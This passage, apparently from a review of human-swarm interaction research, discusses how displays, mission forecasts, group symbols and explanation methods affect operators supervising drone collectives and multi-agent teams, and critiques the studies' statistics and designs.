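All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but the test compares the four versions together. It shows that they were not all alike, but not, for example, that mixed transparency was better than central. The safest conclusion is that having some information was better than having none, since the version with no information came last or joint last on every rating.

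The awareness results are weaker than they look. Participants rated nine aspects of their own situation awareness, and only their ratings of the quantity and quality of information they had received differed clearly. These differences mostly confirm that participants noticed the extra information. Of the workload ratings, effort and frustration were highest with no information, while mental demand did not differ significantly.

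The number of points scored did not differ significantly either. Patel and colleagues suggest that practice hid any effect, because pairs improved from one game to the next as they got used to real robots. With only nine pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants liked the mixed version best, although they rated it as more complex than either of its parts and felt they understood the robots better with the central part alone. Choosing the mixed version would make the robots slightly harder to understand but give each operator a better view of what the other was doing. That might be worthwhile where two people often reach for the same object, but a single supervisor would gain nothing from it.

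### Better pictures of a possible target

Supervisors sometimes cannot identify what a drone has found from the image it sends. Researchers have used HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm), a browser-based simulator, to test whether better images help. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 people online to search a park for casualties with a group of simulated drones. The drones sent back low-resolution pictures, and participants had to decide whether each one showed a casualty.

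One group had only these pictures. The other could also request a sharper picture, which appeared only after an available drone had flown to the place, taken it and returned to base. Everyone carried out two eight-minute searches, which together contained 20 possible targets, 12 of them casualties.

| | Low-resolution pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged | 720 | 656 |
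| Judged correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties wrongly dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Other objects taken for casualties | 113 | 37 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |

(The figures for other objects are the remaining errors after subtracting the dismissed casualties.)

The group that could request sharper pictures reported significantly more workload and trust and made far fewer mistakes, but did not identify significantly more casualties, probably because of the delay. Participants judged an average of only 11.5 of the 20 targets, and this group judged 64 fewer in total than the other. If the two groups were the same size and the missing pictures were typical, about 38 of them would have shown casualties. That loss would roughly offset the 34 casualties the group gained by dismissing fewer of them.

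The value of the pictures depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Abioye and colleagues also calculated a combined performance score that gave speed twice the weight of accuracy, and the groups scored about the same. A rescue service with few ground teams might reverse those weights, since every false alarm sends a team to the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy could matter more in such cases.

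Participants requested a sharper picture for 47 per cent of the targets they judged, and were right about 88 per cent of those and 86 per cent of the rest. They probably judged the easy pictures straight away and used the drones' time for the difficult ones. Even so, participants had requested a sharper picture for 31 of the 49 casualties that this group dismissed.

The rise in trust is harder to justify. Both groups supervised the same simulated drones, and the pictures came from a prepared database, so the drones were equally good at finding people for both groups. Participants with the extra option also rated performance more highly. They may have been responding to a feeling of control.

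### Forecasting when the mission will finish

A later series of HARIS experiments added a forecast of the whole mission. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, asked 60 people to deliver 40 parcels by drone within six minutes and a £2,000 budget. The drones chose their own deliveries, and participants could only add or remove drones. Using more drones sped up deliveries but raised costs. Everyone did the task once with a forecast of the completion time and once without.

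The forecast came from predictive formal modelling, which uses a mathematical model of the mission to calculate how likely it is to succeed. The model divides the area into eight regions and the battery charge into five levels, and treats the mission as a series of random moves between these states. Starting from the drones' current positions and batteries, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times. It then finds the delay *T*₀.₉₉ within which 99 per cent of the simulated missions deliver every parcel, and displays

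*t*(forecast) = *t*(now) + *T*₀.₉₉.

This figure is cautious, since most missions would finish sooner. The forecast was green when it was well within six minutes, yellow when it was close and red when it was over. The software also repeated the calculation with one more and one fewer drone, and the buttons for adding and removing drones showed how much time each choice would gain or lose.

With the forecast, participants delivered an average of 39.55 parcels instead of 38.80 and finished in 314 seconds instead of 329. These differences are small but statistically significant, and the 40-parcel limit left little room for a larger gain in deliveries. The benefit is clearer in the number of people who finished on time, which was 46 out of 60 with the forecast and 29 without it. The cost per parcel was practically the same. Average workload did not differ significantly, at 4.77 with the forecast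 and 4.74 without it.

The forecast seems to have helped people act earlier. Without it, they used fewer drones for most of the mission and then added more near the end, probably because they realised late that they were falling behind. Catching up was expensive because each extra drone cost more to run than the one before. Running *n* drones cost £(0.1*n*² + 1.3) per second, so a sixth drone added £1.10 per second and a tenth added £1.90.

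The follow-up, *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), reports on 180 participants, but 60 of them were in the 2024 experiment. The study used the 120 new participants to test whether the forecast had to be accurate. Half compared no forecast with a random one, and the other half compared the random forecast with the real one.

| Comparison (60 people each) | Finished on time | Average number of drones | Cost per parcel |
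|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast / real forecast | 29 / 46 | 5.79 / 6.10 | £52.85 / £52.83 |
| No forecast / random forecast | 25 / 46 | 5.57 / 6.45 | £51.46 / £54.40 |
| Random forecast / real forecast | 49 / 46 | 6.68 / 6.29 | £55.47 / £53.51 |

As in the 2024 study, people finished more often when they had a forecast. But a random forecast produced at least as many finishers as the real one, so the results do not support the idea that the gain in speed came from the forecast's accuracy. In the direct comparison, people with the real forecast were more efficient, using significantly fewer drones and spending about £2 less per parcel.

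The random forecast was not a neutral placebo, however. Whenever it updated, it added a random 200 to 400 seconds to the current time, so after 160 seconds it always predicted that the mission would miss the six-minute limit. This must have pushed people to add drones, which made deliveries faster and more expensive. A permanent warning that the mission was late might have had much the same effect.

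Other features of the design make it hard to isolate the value of the forecast. In both forecast conditions, the buttons showed the extra cost of adding a drone, which people without a forecast had to work out for themselves, a problem Abioye and colleagues acknowledge. The budget was also so tight that only 4 of the 60 people in the original experiment met it with the real forecast and 3 without. When the researchers allowed 10 per cent more, 35 people met both limits with the forecast and 19 without.

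Workload did not differ significantly in any of the three comparisons. The follow-up claims that it was equivalent, but the published intervals do not fit the averages. For the original experiment, the difference of 0.03 lies outside its interval of −0.32 to −0.281. It is safer to conclude that the researchers detected no increase. They also measured trust but discarded the answers because the questionnaire was not reliable enough, so the experiments cannot show whether people trusted the real forecast more than the random one. The written comments suggest that some could tell the difference. In the experiment comparing the random forecast with none, five of 20 comments were complaints about the forecast's accuracy, versus one of 20 in the original experiment.

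### Decisions that the supervisor can still make

A displayed item helps a supervisor decide only if they would act differently depending on what it shows. In the delivery task, the supervisor has reason to add a drone if the forecast is seven minutes and to remove one if it is four. One participant described adding and removing drones to stay close to the six-minute mark. But if a drone always flies home when its battery runs low, its exact charge seldom affects what the supervisor does, and they still have to read past it.

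The supervisor also has to know which action the information supports. The convoy participants who saw the age of RoboLeader's report did not know whether an old report was a reason to reject the detour. In the delivery task, by contrast, the button showed how much time pressing it would save.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) provides further evidence that people use information tied to an action. Drone operators took certain actions an average of 6.75 times with an agent that recommended specific steps, compared with 2.25 times without it. Of these, 4.25 followed directly from the agent's advice, so operators took hardly more of these actions on their own initiative. Some of the increase could be due to practice, because everyone completed the scenarios in the same order. More intervention helps only when the advice is right, and the random forecast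 shows how easily a wrong figure can lead people to act.

Timing also matters, because a warning in the last 30 seconds of the delivery task would have been accurate but nearly useless. A new drone would have had little time to deliver anything. Collecting information can also take time that it was meant to save. The forecast updated without any work from the drones, but each sharper picture of a casualty took a drone away for a round trip. If the pictures had arrived instantly, they might have increased the number of casualties found.

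Finally, the supervisor must be able to take in the information for the whole team. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones on a three-dimensional map with a separate board showing each drone's status. With 10 or 15 drones, their awareness of the drones' status was lower at all three levels of situation awareness than with 5. The number of inspections per drone fell slightly between 5 and 10 drones and more steeply between 10 and 15. A line and a ring for every drone may therefore work well for the four drones in the search but become unreadable for a large team, which is one reason designers replace individual drones with a group symbol.

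## Displaying the group or its individual members

A group symbol can show the group's state, how much support each option has among its members, and what the group is likely to decide. A display can instead draw every agent and let the supervisor read the group's behaviour from the overall pattern. A supervisor of four search drones needs to see the individuals because each one has a different job, but a supervisor of several hundred mainly needs to know what the whole group is about to do, because no single drone matters much.

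*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of display using the task described earlier, in which one operator supervises four collectives of 200 simulated drones that are choosing new hub sites. A companion paper by Roundtree and colleagues, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, examined whether the results depend on how much of the choice the drones make themselves.

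### How a collective chooses a site

Each collective has to choose the most valuable site within range twice, the second time from its hub's new position. There are 16 sites, and none appears on the map until a drone has found it. A collective reaches a choice in four steps:

1. Uncommitted drones explore. A drone that finds a site estimates its value and flies back to the hub to report it.
2. Inside the hub, drones that favour a site try to recruit others to it. They also recheck its value from time to time.
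3. When 60 of the 200 drones (30 per cent) favour the same site, the collective commits to it.
4. When support reaches 100 drones, the collective moves its hub to the site, and the operator can no longer intervene.

The operator has three commands. "Investigate" makes ten uncommitted drones favour a site, and the operator can repeat it to add more. A single "abandon" command makes a collective drop a site, and the drones favouring it become uncommitted again. "Decide" sends the collective to a site immediately, provided the site already has 30 per cent support. Drones receive commands only while they are inside the hub, to imitate the limits of real communication.

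The researchers used two decision models. In the autonomous model (M2 in the papers), a collective can complete all four steps without help. Drones return sooner from nearby sites and can start recruiting earlier, which would favour those sites, so the model adds a delay that accounts for distance. It also makes drones interact more often so that the decision does not take too long. In the operator-led model (M3), the drones find and assess sites but cannot build a consensus, so the operator has to build support with investigate commands and make the final choice.

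### Two displays of the same drones

The individual display shows all 800 drones. Uncommitted drones are yellow, drones that favour a site are green, and committed or moving drones are blue. When many drones favour one site, they form a visible stream between it and the hub. Each site is shown as a box, with brighter green for more valuable sites.

The group display does not show individual drones. Each hub is a rectangle with one quadrant for each state (uncommitted, favouring, committed and moving), and a quadrant brightens as more drones enter that state. The top half of a site's icon is green to show its value, and the bottom half is blue to show its support. A blue outline appears around the site when support passes 30 per cent. During a move, a green outline travels from the hub to the site.

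Both displays also log the operator's commands and have pop-up windows with exact numbers. A hub's window shows the number of drones in each state, and a site's window shows the percentage of each collective that supports that site.

The analysis covers 28 people who used the individual display at Oregon State University and 28 others who used the group display at Vanderbilt University. For each of the two decision models, every participant completed an easy run of about ten minutes, in which valuable sites were close to the hubs, and a hard run, in which they were further away. About once a minute, the researchers asked a question that tested perception ("What collectives are investigating Target 3?"), comprehension (which collective has majority support for a site) or prediction (whether support for a site will fall).

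The two groups took part in separate studies, so they differed in more than the display. They used different screens, and the Vanderbilt participants also worked with a third decision model. As a result, all the Vanderbilt participants had completed an extra session before using the operator-led model, and about half had completed one before using the autonomous model. This practice could explain some of the group display's advantage.

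### Comprehension, decisions and workload

With the autonomous model, people who used the group display answered more questions correctly and more often helped a collective reach the best site.

| Autonomous model | Individual display | Group display |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Perception questions | 59% | 92% |
| Comprehension questions | 72% | 88% |
| Prediction questions | 65% | 90% |
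| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Best site chosen, easy runs | 81% | 94% |
| Best site chosen, hard runs | 66% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Average value of the chosen site | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 | 57 |

The differences in the questions, the choice of the best site and the decision time are statistically significant, but those in average value and overall workload are not.

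Roundtree and colleagues also ran the collectives without supervision, and the collectives chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time. Supervision with the individual display therefore hardly improved accuracy, although it saved about half a minute per decision. Supervision with the group display improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points and saved about 50 seconds per decision.

The practical gain is smaller than it looks from these percentages. The value of the chosen sites ranged from 67 to 97, and the average differed by less than two points between displays, so many of the wrong choices must have been nearly as good as the right one. The tests on decisions also treat all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The tests on comprehension avoid this problem because they use one score per person.

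The group symbols may not explain the comprehension result. Sixteen of the 24 questions needed information from the pop-up windows, which both displays had. People with the group display kept the window of the site that was eventually chosen open for 31 per cent of the decision time, compared with 22 per cent for people with the individual display. The group-display users may have answered better partly because they had the exact figures in front of them. People with the individual display also often confused the Roman numerals of the collectives with the ordinary numbers of the sites. This confusion would have lowered their scores, but it has little to do with drawing individual drones, since both displays used the same numbering.

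The group display was slightly more cluttered than the individual display by the researchers' measure. All 800 drones together cover about 2.5 per cent of the screen, while a single site window covers 1.6 per cent, so two open windows take up more room than all the drones. At this team size, the group display probably helped because people did not have to judge support from a crowd of moving dots. Space would become a problem in much larger teams, because with 10,000 drones in each collective, icons of the same size would need more area than the whole screen has.

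The workload results are harder to interpret. With the autonomous model, people who used the group display reported significantly more mental demand, possibly because they had to work out from the icons and windows what users of the individual display could see in the drones' movements. Their overall workload score was still about five points lower, and the "performance" part of the questionnaire accounts for the whole gap (5.1 against 10.7). Roundtree and colleagues take the higher performance score to mean that people with the individual display felt more successful. On the standard NASA-TLX, however, a high performance score means that someone felt unsuccessful. The six scores in this study also add up to the overall workload score, which makes sense only if a high performance score is bad. People with the individual display therefore probably felt less successful, which is consistent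 with their results.

With the individual display, people who scored higher on a test of mentally rotating objects answered slightly more questions correctly, with correlations of up to 0.27. The researchers found no such link with the group display, which they consider an advantage because an organisation can't always choose operators for their spatial skills.

### When the operator has to make the choice

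The operator-led model changed some of these results, and not always in the same direction for both displays.

| Measure | Individual display: autonomous / operator-led | Group display: autonomous / operator-led |
|---|---|---|
| Perception questions answered correctly | 59% / 80% | 92% / 94% |
| Comprehension questions | 72% / 65% | 88% / 91% |
| Prediction questions | 65% / 52% | 90% / 77% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.9 / 5.9 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
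| Overall workload | 62 / 60 | 57 / 51 |
| Frustration (part of workload) | 7.4 / 3.8 | 4.7 / 7.1 |
| Investigate commands per decision | 2.1 / 8.7 | 1.8 / 4.7 |

People with the individual display did much better on the perception questions when they had to make the choices themselves. This may be because an operator who must build support for a site has to know which collectives are investigating it, while one who supervises the autonomous model can let the drones carry on without looking closely. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone used the operator-led model last.

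Practice cannot explain why predictions got worse. An operator using the autonomous model can often forecast support from the values of the sites, since the drones tend to move towards the best one, whereas support in the operator-led model depends on the operator's commands and how quickly the drones carry them out. Roundtree and colleagues likewise suggest that the autonomous model was easier to predict because it behaved as operators expected. The drop was statistically significant only for the group display, but the averages fell by 13 points with both displays.

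The self-ratings suggest that the group display is most useful when the drones decide for themselves. With the individual display, people felt that they understood the collectives well only when directing them. With the group display, they felt nearly the same understanding whether or not they were directing the collectives. Supervisors of autonomous agents spend most of their time watching software make the decisions.

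The group display reduced overall workload significantly only in the operator-led model. In that model, people who used it issued about half as many investigate commands per decision as people with the individual display, perhaps because the blue outline made it obvious when a site had enough support. They were also more frustrated, whereas in the autonomous model people with the group display were less frustrated. The sites chosen with the group display were worth 92.2 on average, compared with 89.5 for the individual display. This difference was significant, unlike the one in the autonomous model.

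In the companion paper, no combination of model and display was best on every measure. These results are a reason to test a group display with the decision software it will accompany, because a display that works well for monitoring a group may not work as well for directing it.

### Trouble with the abandon command

The abandon command caused problems with both displays. In the autonomous model, 44 per cent of the sites that people abandoned with the group display were the most valuable available, compared with 32 per cent with the individual display. The difference is not significant, and the percentages come from few events because people issued only about one abandon command per ten decisions. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the value of a site was harder to see when it occupied only half the icon. But some of these commands may have been sensible, because an operator who wants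 to stop two collectives from moving to the same site has to make one of them abandon it, even if it is the best site within reach.

Operators also repeated abandon commands that had already taken effect. Roundtree and colleagues suggest this happened because a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind when the hub moved to a new site. Drones receive commands only inside the hub, so these drones would never receive the command to abandon a site and might continue to explore it.

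Suppose four drones get lost in this way and the operator then tells the collective to abandon Target 3. The drones in the hub obey, but the four outside it do not, so the window for Target 3 still shows 2 per cent support. The operator expects zero and concludes that the command has failed. Sending it again has no effect because the four drones are not in the hub to receive it. On the individual display, the operator might see the four drones still flying to Target 3 and draw the same wrong conclusion.

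The command log would not have cleared this up, because it gave the operator no sign that the drones within reach had received an abandon command and obeyed it. The circle beside an investigate command turned from green to red once ten drones had acknowledged the command, but the circle beside an abandon command stayed green because that command remained in force until the collective made its decision or the operator cancelled it.

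People rarely repeated abandon commands in the autonomous model. The number of abandon commands exceeded the number of abandoned sites by an average of 1.2 per cent with the individual display and 2.7 per cent with the group display, although some people reached 25 per cent in the hard runs. In the operator-led model, the averages rose to 6.9 and 6.5 per cent. The displays did not differ significantly, which fits the explanation, since neither showed that some drones were out of contact. The explanation remains a conjecture because the researchers did not check whether drones had got lost before each repeated command, and some repetitions could have been accidental clicks.

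One of their proposed remedies is to show zero support as soon as the operator issues the command. This would match what operators expect and probably stop the repetition, but the display would be wrong while four drones were still flying to the site, and it would hide a command that had really failed. They also suggest removing lost drones from the map after a while, which would hide the loss of equipment. A better suggestion, from the companion paper, is to show how many drones the collective has lost. A message such as "abandoned by 196 drones, 4 out of contact" would explain the remaining support and make clear that repeating the command is useless. Nobody in these studies tested these remedies.

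### What each display can conceal

The lost drones are an example of a wider problem with summaries. A single number for the whole group does not distinguish between situations that require different responses. A support figure of 2 per cent could mean that the command is still on its way, and the operator should wait; that some drones cannot receive it, and the operator should look for them; or that the collective is recruiting for the site again, and the operator should intervene.

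The symbols in Roundtree and colleagues' display hide other information that matters to the operator. The blue half of a site's icon shows the level of support from the collective that most favours the site, but doesn't identify that collective. The icon looks the same if a second collective also favours the site. The operator is responsible for preventing such conflicts, so they have to open the site's window to check for them.

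A hub's quadrants have a similar limitation, because they show how many drones favour a site but not which one. A quadrant is equally bright whether 50 drones favour Target 8 or 25 favour Target 8 and 25 favour Target 5. In the first case the collective is ten drones short of committing to Target 8, while in the second it may be heading for a deadlock. Roundtree and colleagues propose adding the leading site to the hub's icon, with "F8" meaning that the collective favours Target 8. That would make the likely decision easier to see, but a narrow lead would look the same as unanimous support. Adding one more item, the runner-up with its share of the support, would solve this.

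Drawing every drone makes a split easier to notice, since the operator can see two streams leaving the hub. It is much harder to judge whether a stream contains 55 drones or 60, and the collective commits at exactly 60. A plot of positions also leaves out non-spatial information, such as whether a drone has received the latest command. The individual display showed more data about each lost drone than the group display did, but it lacked this command information, which would have explained the drone's behaviour.

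Which display is better also depends on the task. In one earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues review, people guided a swarm to a destination or away from an area, sometimes around obstacles. They did worse with abstract displays than with a plot of every member. This is plausible because an obstacle can hold up a few robots while the centre of the swarm moves on. In another experiment, which the companion paper describes, people predicted where a swarm would be about as well with an ellipse around the swarm as with the position and heading of every robot.

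Heat maps and other aggregate displays can reduce workload, but operators often still want access to single robots to diagnose faults, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Designers can provide both through filters or summaries that open into more detail. Supervisors of language-model agents have a similar need when they must find out which of several agents introduced a mistake into a shared answer.

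### How workload grows with the team

One argument for a group symbol is that supervising agents one by one becomes too demanding as their number grows. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, found that mental workload rose markedly when people supervised two agents instead of one. The agents were an assistant that recommends unmanned vehicles for a mission and a system that keeps a ship on its planned course. In the first experiment, 12 students supervised either one agent at a time or two at once. The total number of tasks was the same, so any difference came from dividing attention between the agents.

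Average workload rose from 39.8 with one agent at a time to 48.3 with two at once. Self-rated situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6, and people found it harder to keep track of what the agents were doing. Workload was also slightly higher with agents of different types (45.4) than with agents of the same type (42.7). With two agents at once, awareness was also lower when their types differed.

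People who use two types of agents have to keep in mind how each type behaves. Mixing types could also make a group symbol harder to design, since a vehicle planner and a ship's control system have few states in common. The 200 drones in each of Roundtree and colleagues' collectives were all alike, so four quadrants were enough. The evidence on agent type is weak, though. In a second experiment with 22 students, type had no significant effect on workload, awareness or accuracy.

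The second experiment also compared two levels of transparency. At the lower level, the vehicle assistant showed only its order of preference, and the ship system marked only abnormal values. At the higher level, the assistant also showed its calculations, and the ship system analysed the values to help with the diagnosis. On average over both types of team, the higher level reduced workload from 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75 to 82 per cent. It also improved self-rated awareness.

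Xu and colleagues conclude that more transparency can offset some of the burden of supervising several agents. Their results support this for displays that take over part of the operator's work. In their study, the higher transparency level did calculations and part of the diagnosis for the operator. The results don't show that the benefit would persist with ten or a hundred agents, each with its own panel of reasoning. The agents also worked separately, so operators didn't have to understand how one agent affected another.

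A team may also change size during a mission, as when drones fail or new ones arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects workload by showing 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying as a flock. Every clip showed the drones individually, in four colours. Partway through, one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the flock had between 4 and 20 drones, and its size changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the second, it had between 8 and 24 drones, and its size changed by up to 16.

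People generally rated a flock of a given size as equally or less demanding if it had grown slightly since the previous clip than if its size had stayed the same, and as equally or more demanding if it had shrunk slightly. Hunt and colleagues interpret the second result as effort carried over from the larger flock. Both effects on workload disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, which they attribute to a kind of mental reset. Accuracy barely changed after small changes in size, but it fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

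These patterns are tentative because the researchers report no statistical tests for them. Habit could also explain the effects of small changes more simply. Someone who has just given a flock of 14 a high rating may give a flock of 12 a similar one without feeling any leftover effort. Participants' comments support the idea of a shock more clearly, as several described sudden increases as stressful or surprising.

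Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones in small steps where possible, and suggest that a large change could clear the lingering effects of earlier effort. Adding many drones at once would be risky, however, because accuracy fell after large increases. They also acknowledge that software could usually detect a missing drone, leaving the operator free for harder problems. A group display would not show the loss, but a count that dropped from 20 to 19 would reveal it without anyone having to watch the flock.

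## Whether supervisors can say why the agents acted

People who saw a symbol for each collective were better at saying which sites the drones favoured and what would happen next. Few experiments also test whether people can explain why the agents behaved as they did. A supervisor may need the reason to correct a recurring fault, judge whether the agents will make the same choice again, or answer for the outcome.

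### Three meanings of "justify"

Suppose drone 2 is still following the ball and someone asks the supervisor to justify this. The request could mean three different things:

| What the supervisor has to do | Example answer about drone 2 | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| State the cause | The software rated the object as probably a person | Compare the answer with what actually produced the action |
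| Predict the next action | It will keep following until its battery runs low | See what the drone does |
| Defend the action as right | A possible casualty matters more than unsearched ground | Ask judges to apply an agreed standard |

A supervisor may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a supervisor who has noticed that drones never abandon an object can predict drone 2's behaviour without knowing the cause, while one who knows the cause exactly may be unable to defend chasing a ball. Justification accuracy, as defined earlier, concerns only the cause.

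Even a question about why an agent acted can have several correct answers. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, distinguishes questions about an action, the plan behind it and the priorities behind the plan. In Montese's example, a self-driving car changing lanes brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. One answer is that it braked to avoid a collision, and another is that it put safety ahead of the lane change. If the answer key contained only one of these, a supervisor who gave the other would wrongly fail.

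In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several ways of testing whether people understand an agent. Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to check, but people can guess correctly without understanding the agent, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. Researchers can also check whether people recognize an agent's goal by training several agents to pursue different goals and asking which goal a particular agent has. Intermediate goals are harder to test because there is no agreed way to establish what they are.

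The best of these tests for causes is counterfactual. People say what would have to change for the agent to act differently, and researchers rerun the agent with that change. If a supervisor thinks drone 4 turned because drone 3's battery was low, researchers can replay the search with drone 3's battery full. If drone 4 still turns, its turn did not depend on the low battery. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this test is too easy when the display has already shown people the answer.

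Many studies instead ask people to rate explanations. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants judged how adequately computer-generated rationales justified an agent's moves in the arcade game Frogger. They preferred rationales that fitted the situation and showed awareness of the surroundings. One participant favoured a rationale because the move brought the frog closer to its goal. These are sensible reasons to find a rationale plausible, but they do not show what produced the move, since a false rationale that fitted the scene could have scored just as well.

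Ratings have a similar limit when an explanation is meant to justify an action. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes software that explains what else a robot could have done and why that would have been worse under the robot's norms. Researchers showed 89 people transcripts of these explanations and measured their trust, their mental model of the robot and how intelligible they found the answers. Such a justification can show that the robot followed its norms, but people could understand and trust it even if the norms were bad.

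Researchers can also let people answer in their own words. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) analysed 244 written justifications that participants gave for their own decisions. Most relied on the evidence the participant considered most important, and some seemed to start from the software's conclusion. The researchers sorted the answers by type of reasoning, which does not show whether the justifications were accurate.

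A literature search found no experiment that both varied displays of reasoning, targets and group membership separately and scored supervisors' justifications. These displays can therefore be compared only across separate studies, which used different tasks and questions.

### The reasons people ask for and give

Researchers can learn what a display should explain by asking experts, as earlier researchers had done with specialists in motion planning. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn surveyed 26 people with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics. The survey described a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested causes and listed the questions they would ask to diagnose the problem.

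| Subject | Times suggested as a cause | Times asked about | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What percentage of the drones agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Will the route avoid collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the drones exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group have this task? |
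| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

Consensus, communication and scheduling all concern relations between drones. Together they account for 57 of the 100 causes the experts suggested and 32 of the 57 questions they asked, so a panel that explained only each drone's own reasoning could leave out more than half of both. The experts also suggested communication as a cause three times as often as they asked about it, so a designer who included only what supervisors ask for might omit a common cause of failure.

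The survey also shows how easily people can think of a plausible reason. One expert suggested that the swarm had stopped to charge its batteries as planned. Another thought that it probably hadn't stopped at all and was avoiding obstacles. Both answers are reasonable, but nobody could mark either right or wrong because the scenario was hypothetical.

In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, developers of language-model agents also wanted different things from transparency. One wanted to scroll through the agents' messages as in a group chat, while another wanted metrics and fact checkers to validate the output. The chat could help someone find out what caused a result, and the fact checker could help them decide whether to defend it.

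Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reasons non-experts gave for agents' actions. Thirty participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. A third saw only the play, and the others also received one of two types of automatic explanation. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new situations and explained its behaviour in their own words, which produced 240 explanations.

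Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the situation, such as the number of buildings. Future actions were the next most common. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and then attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, because the barracks make it possible to train the soldiers who carry out the attack. A display that showed only the conditions for the current action would leave out the later actions that people often include when they give reasons.

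Participants mentioned causes even when they had received no explanation, which suggests that a supervisor's ability to give a reason is not evidence that the display has worked. The analysis counted the kinds of things participants mentioned but did not score whether their explanations were true.

### Explaining what a robot team has learned

The true reason is especially hard to find when agents have learned their behaviour by trial and error, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) explains such policies by building a simplified graph of what the agents do.

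Their example has a drone and two ground robots. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire. The method works as follows:

1. The software reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether each robot has detected the victim and whether it has completed the rescue. Situations with the same facts become one state in the graph.
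2. It runs the trained robots many times and counts how often each state leads to another. If a state occurs ten times and a rescue follows eight times, that transition has a probability of 0.8.
3. It finds the most probable route from the start to the completion of all the tasks.
4. It picks out the points on this route where robots complete a task. When two robots receive a reward for the same task at the same moment, it records that they cooperated.

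The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Suppose the transitions on one route have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and those on another have probabilities of 0.2 and 1. The products are 0.72 and 0.2, so the software chooses the first route. To search efficiently, it gives each transition with probability *p* a length of −log *p*. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the most probable one. With natural logarithms, the two routes have lengths of 0.33 and 1.61.

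In the example, the graph had 63 states and 577 transitions, far too many for a supervisor to read. The most probable route had eight states, which the last step reduces to this chart:

| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

The software can also use the graph to answer questions. To find out when the drone rescues the victim, it separates the states where the rescue occurs from those where it does not, then looks for the shortest rule that distinguishes them. A simplified version needs only three facts:

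| Drone detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Rescue occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shortest rule is *D* and (*G*₁ or *G*₂), meaning that the drone rescues the victim when the drone and at least one ground robot have detected the victim. For a "why not" question, the software compares the state the user asks about with the states where the action occurs. If only the drone has detected the victim, the software answers that neither ground robot has. Users can also ask what a robot does under certain conditions, and the software reports the robot's most frequent relevant action.

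The method does not let supervisors ask directly why an agent acted. A supervisor who wants to know why the drone rescued the victim has to ask when the drone rescues the victim, and the answer is a general rule. If both ground robots were next to the victim, the rule would not identify which one helped.

The software's designers supplied the fact that a rescue takes two robots. The software uses this to ignore irrelevant information and consider only rescues with a partner. Without this filter, the software's explanation was that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect both the fire and the obstacle. This may match the recorded runs, but it leaves out the partner that the drone needs. The filter also makes the method practical for larger teams. With 19 warehouse robots, the software answered "when" questions in about four seconds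 using the filter. Without it, the software had not finished after an hour.

A supervisor may also want to know why the robots do not follow a different plan. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users list tasks in the order they would prefer and say which robots should do them. For three tasks, the software checks whether

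P(>0)[◊(*τ*₁ ∧ ◊(*τ*₂ ∧ ◊*τ*₃))]

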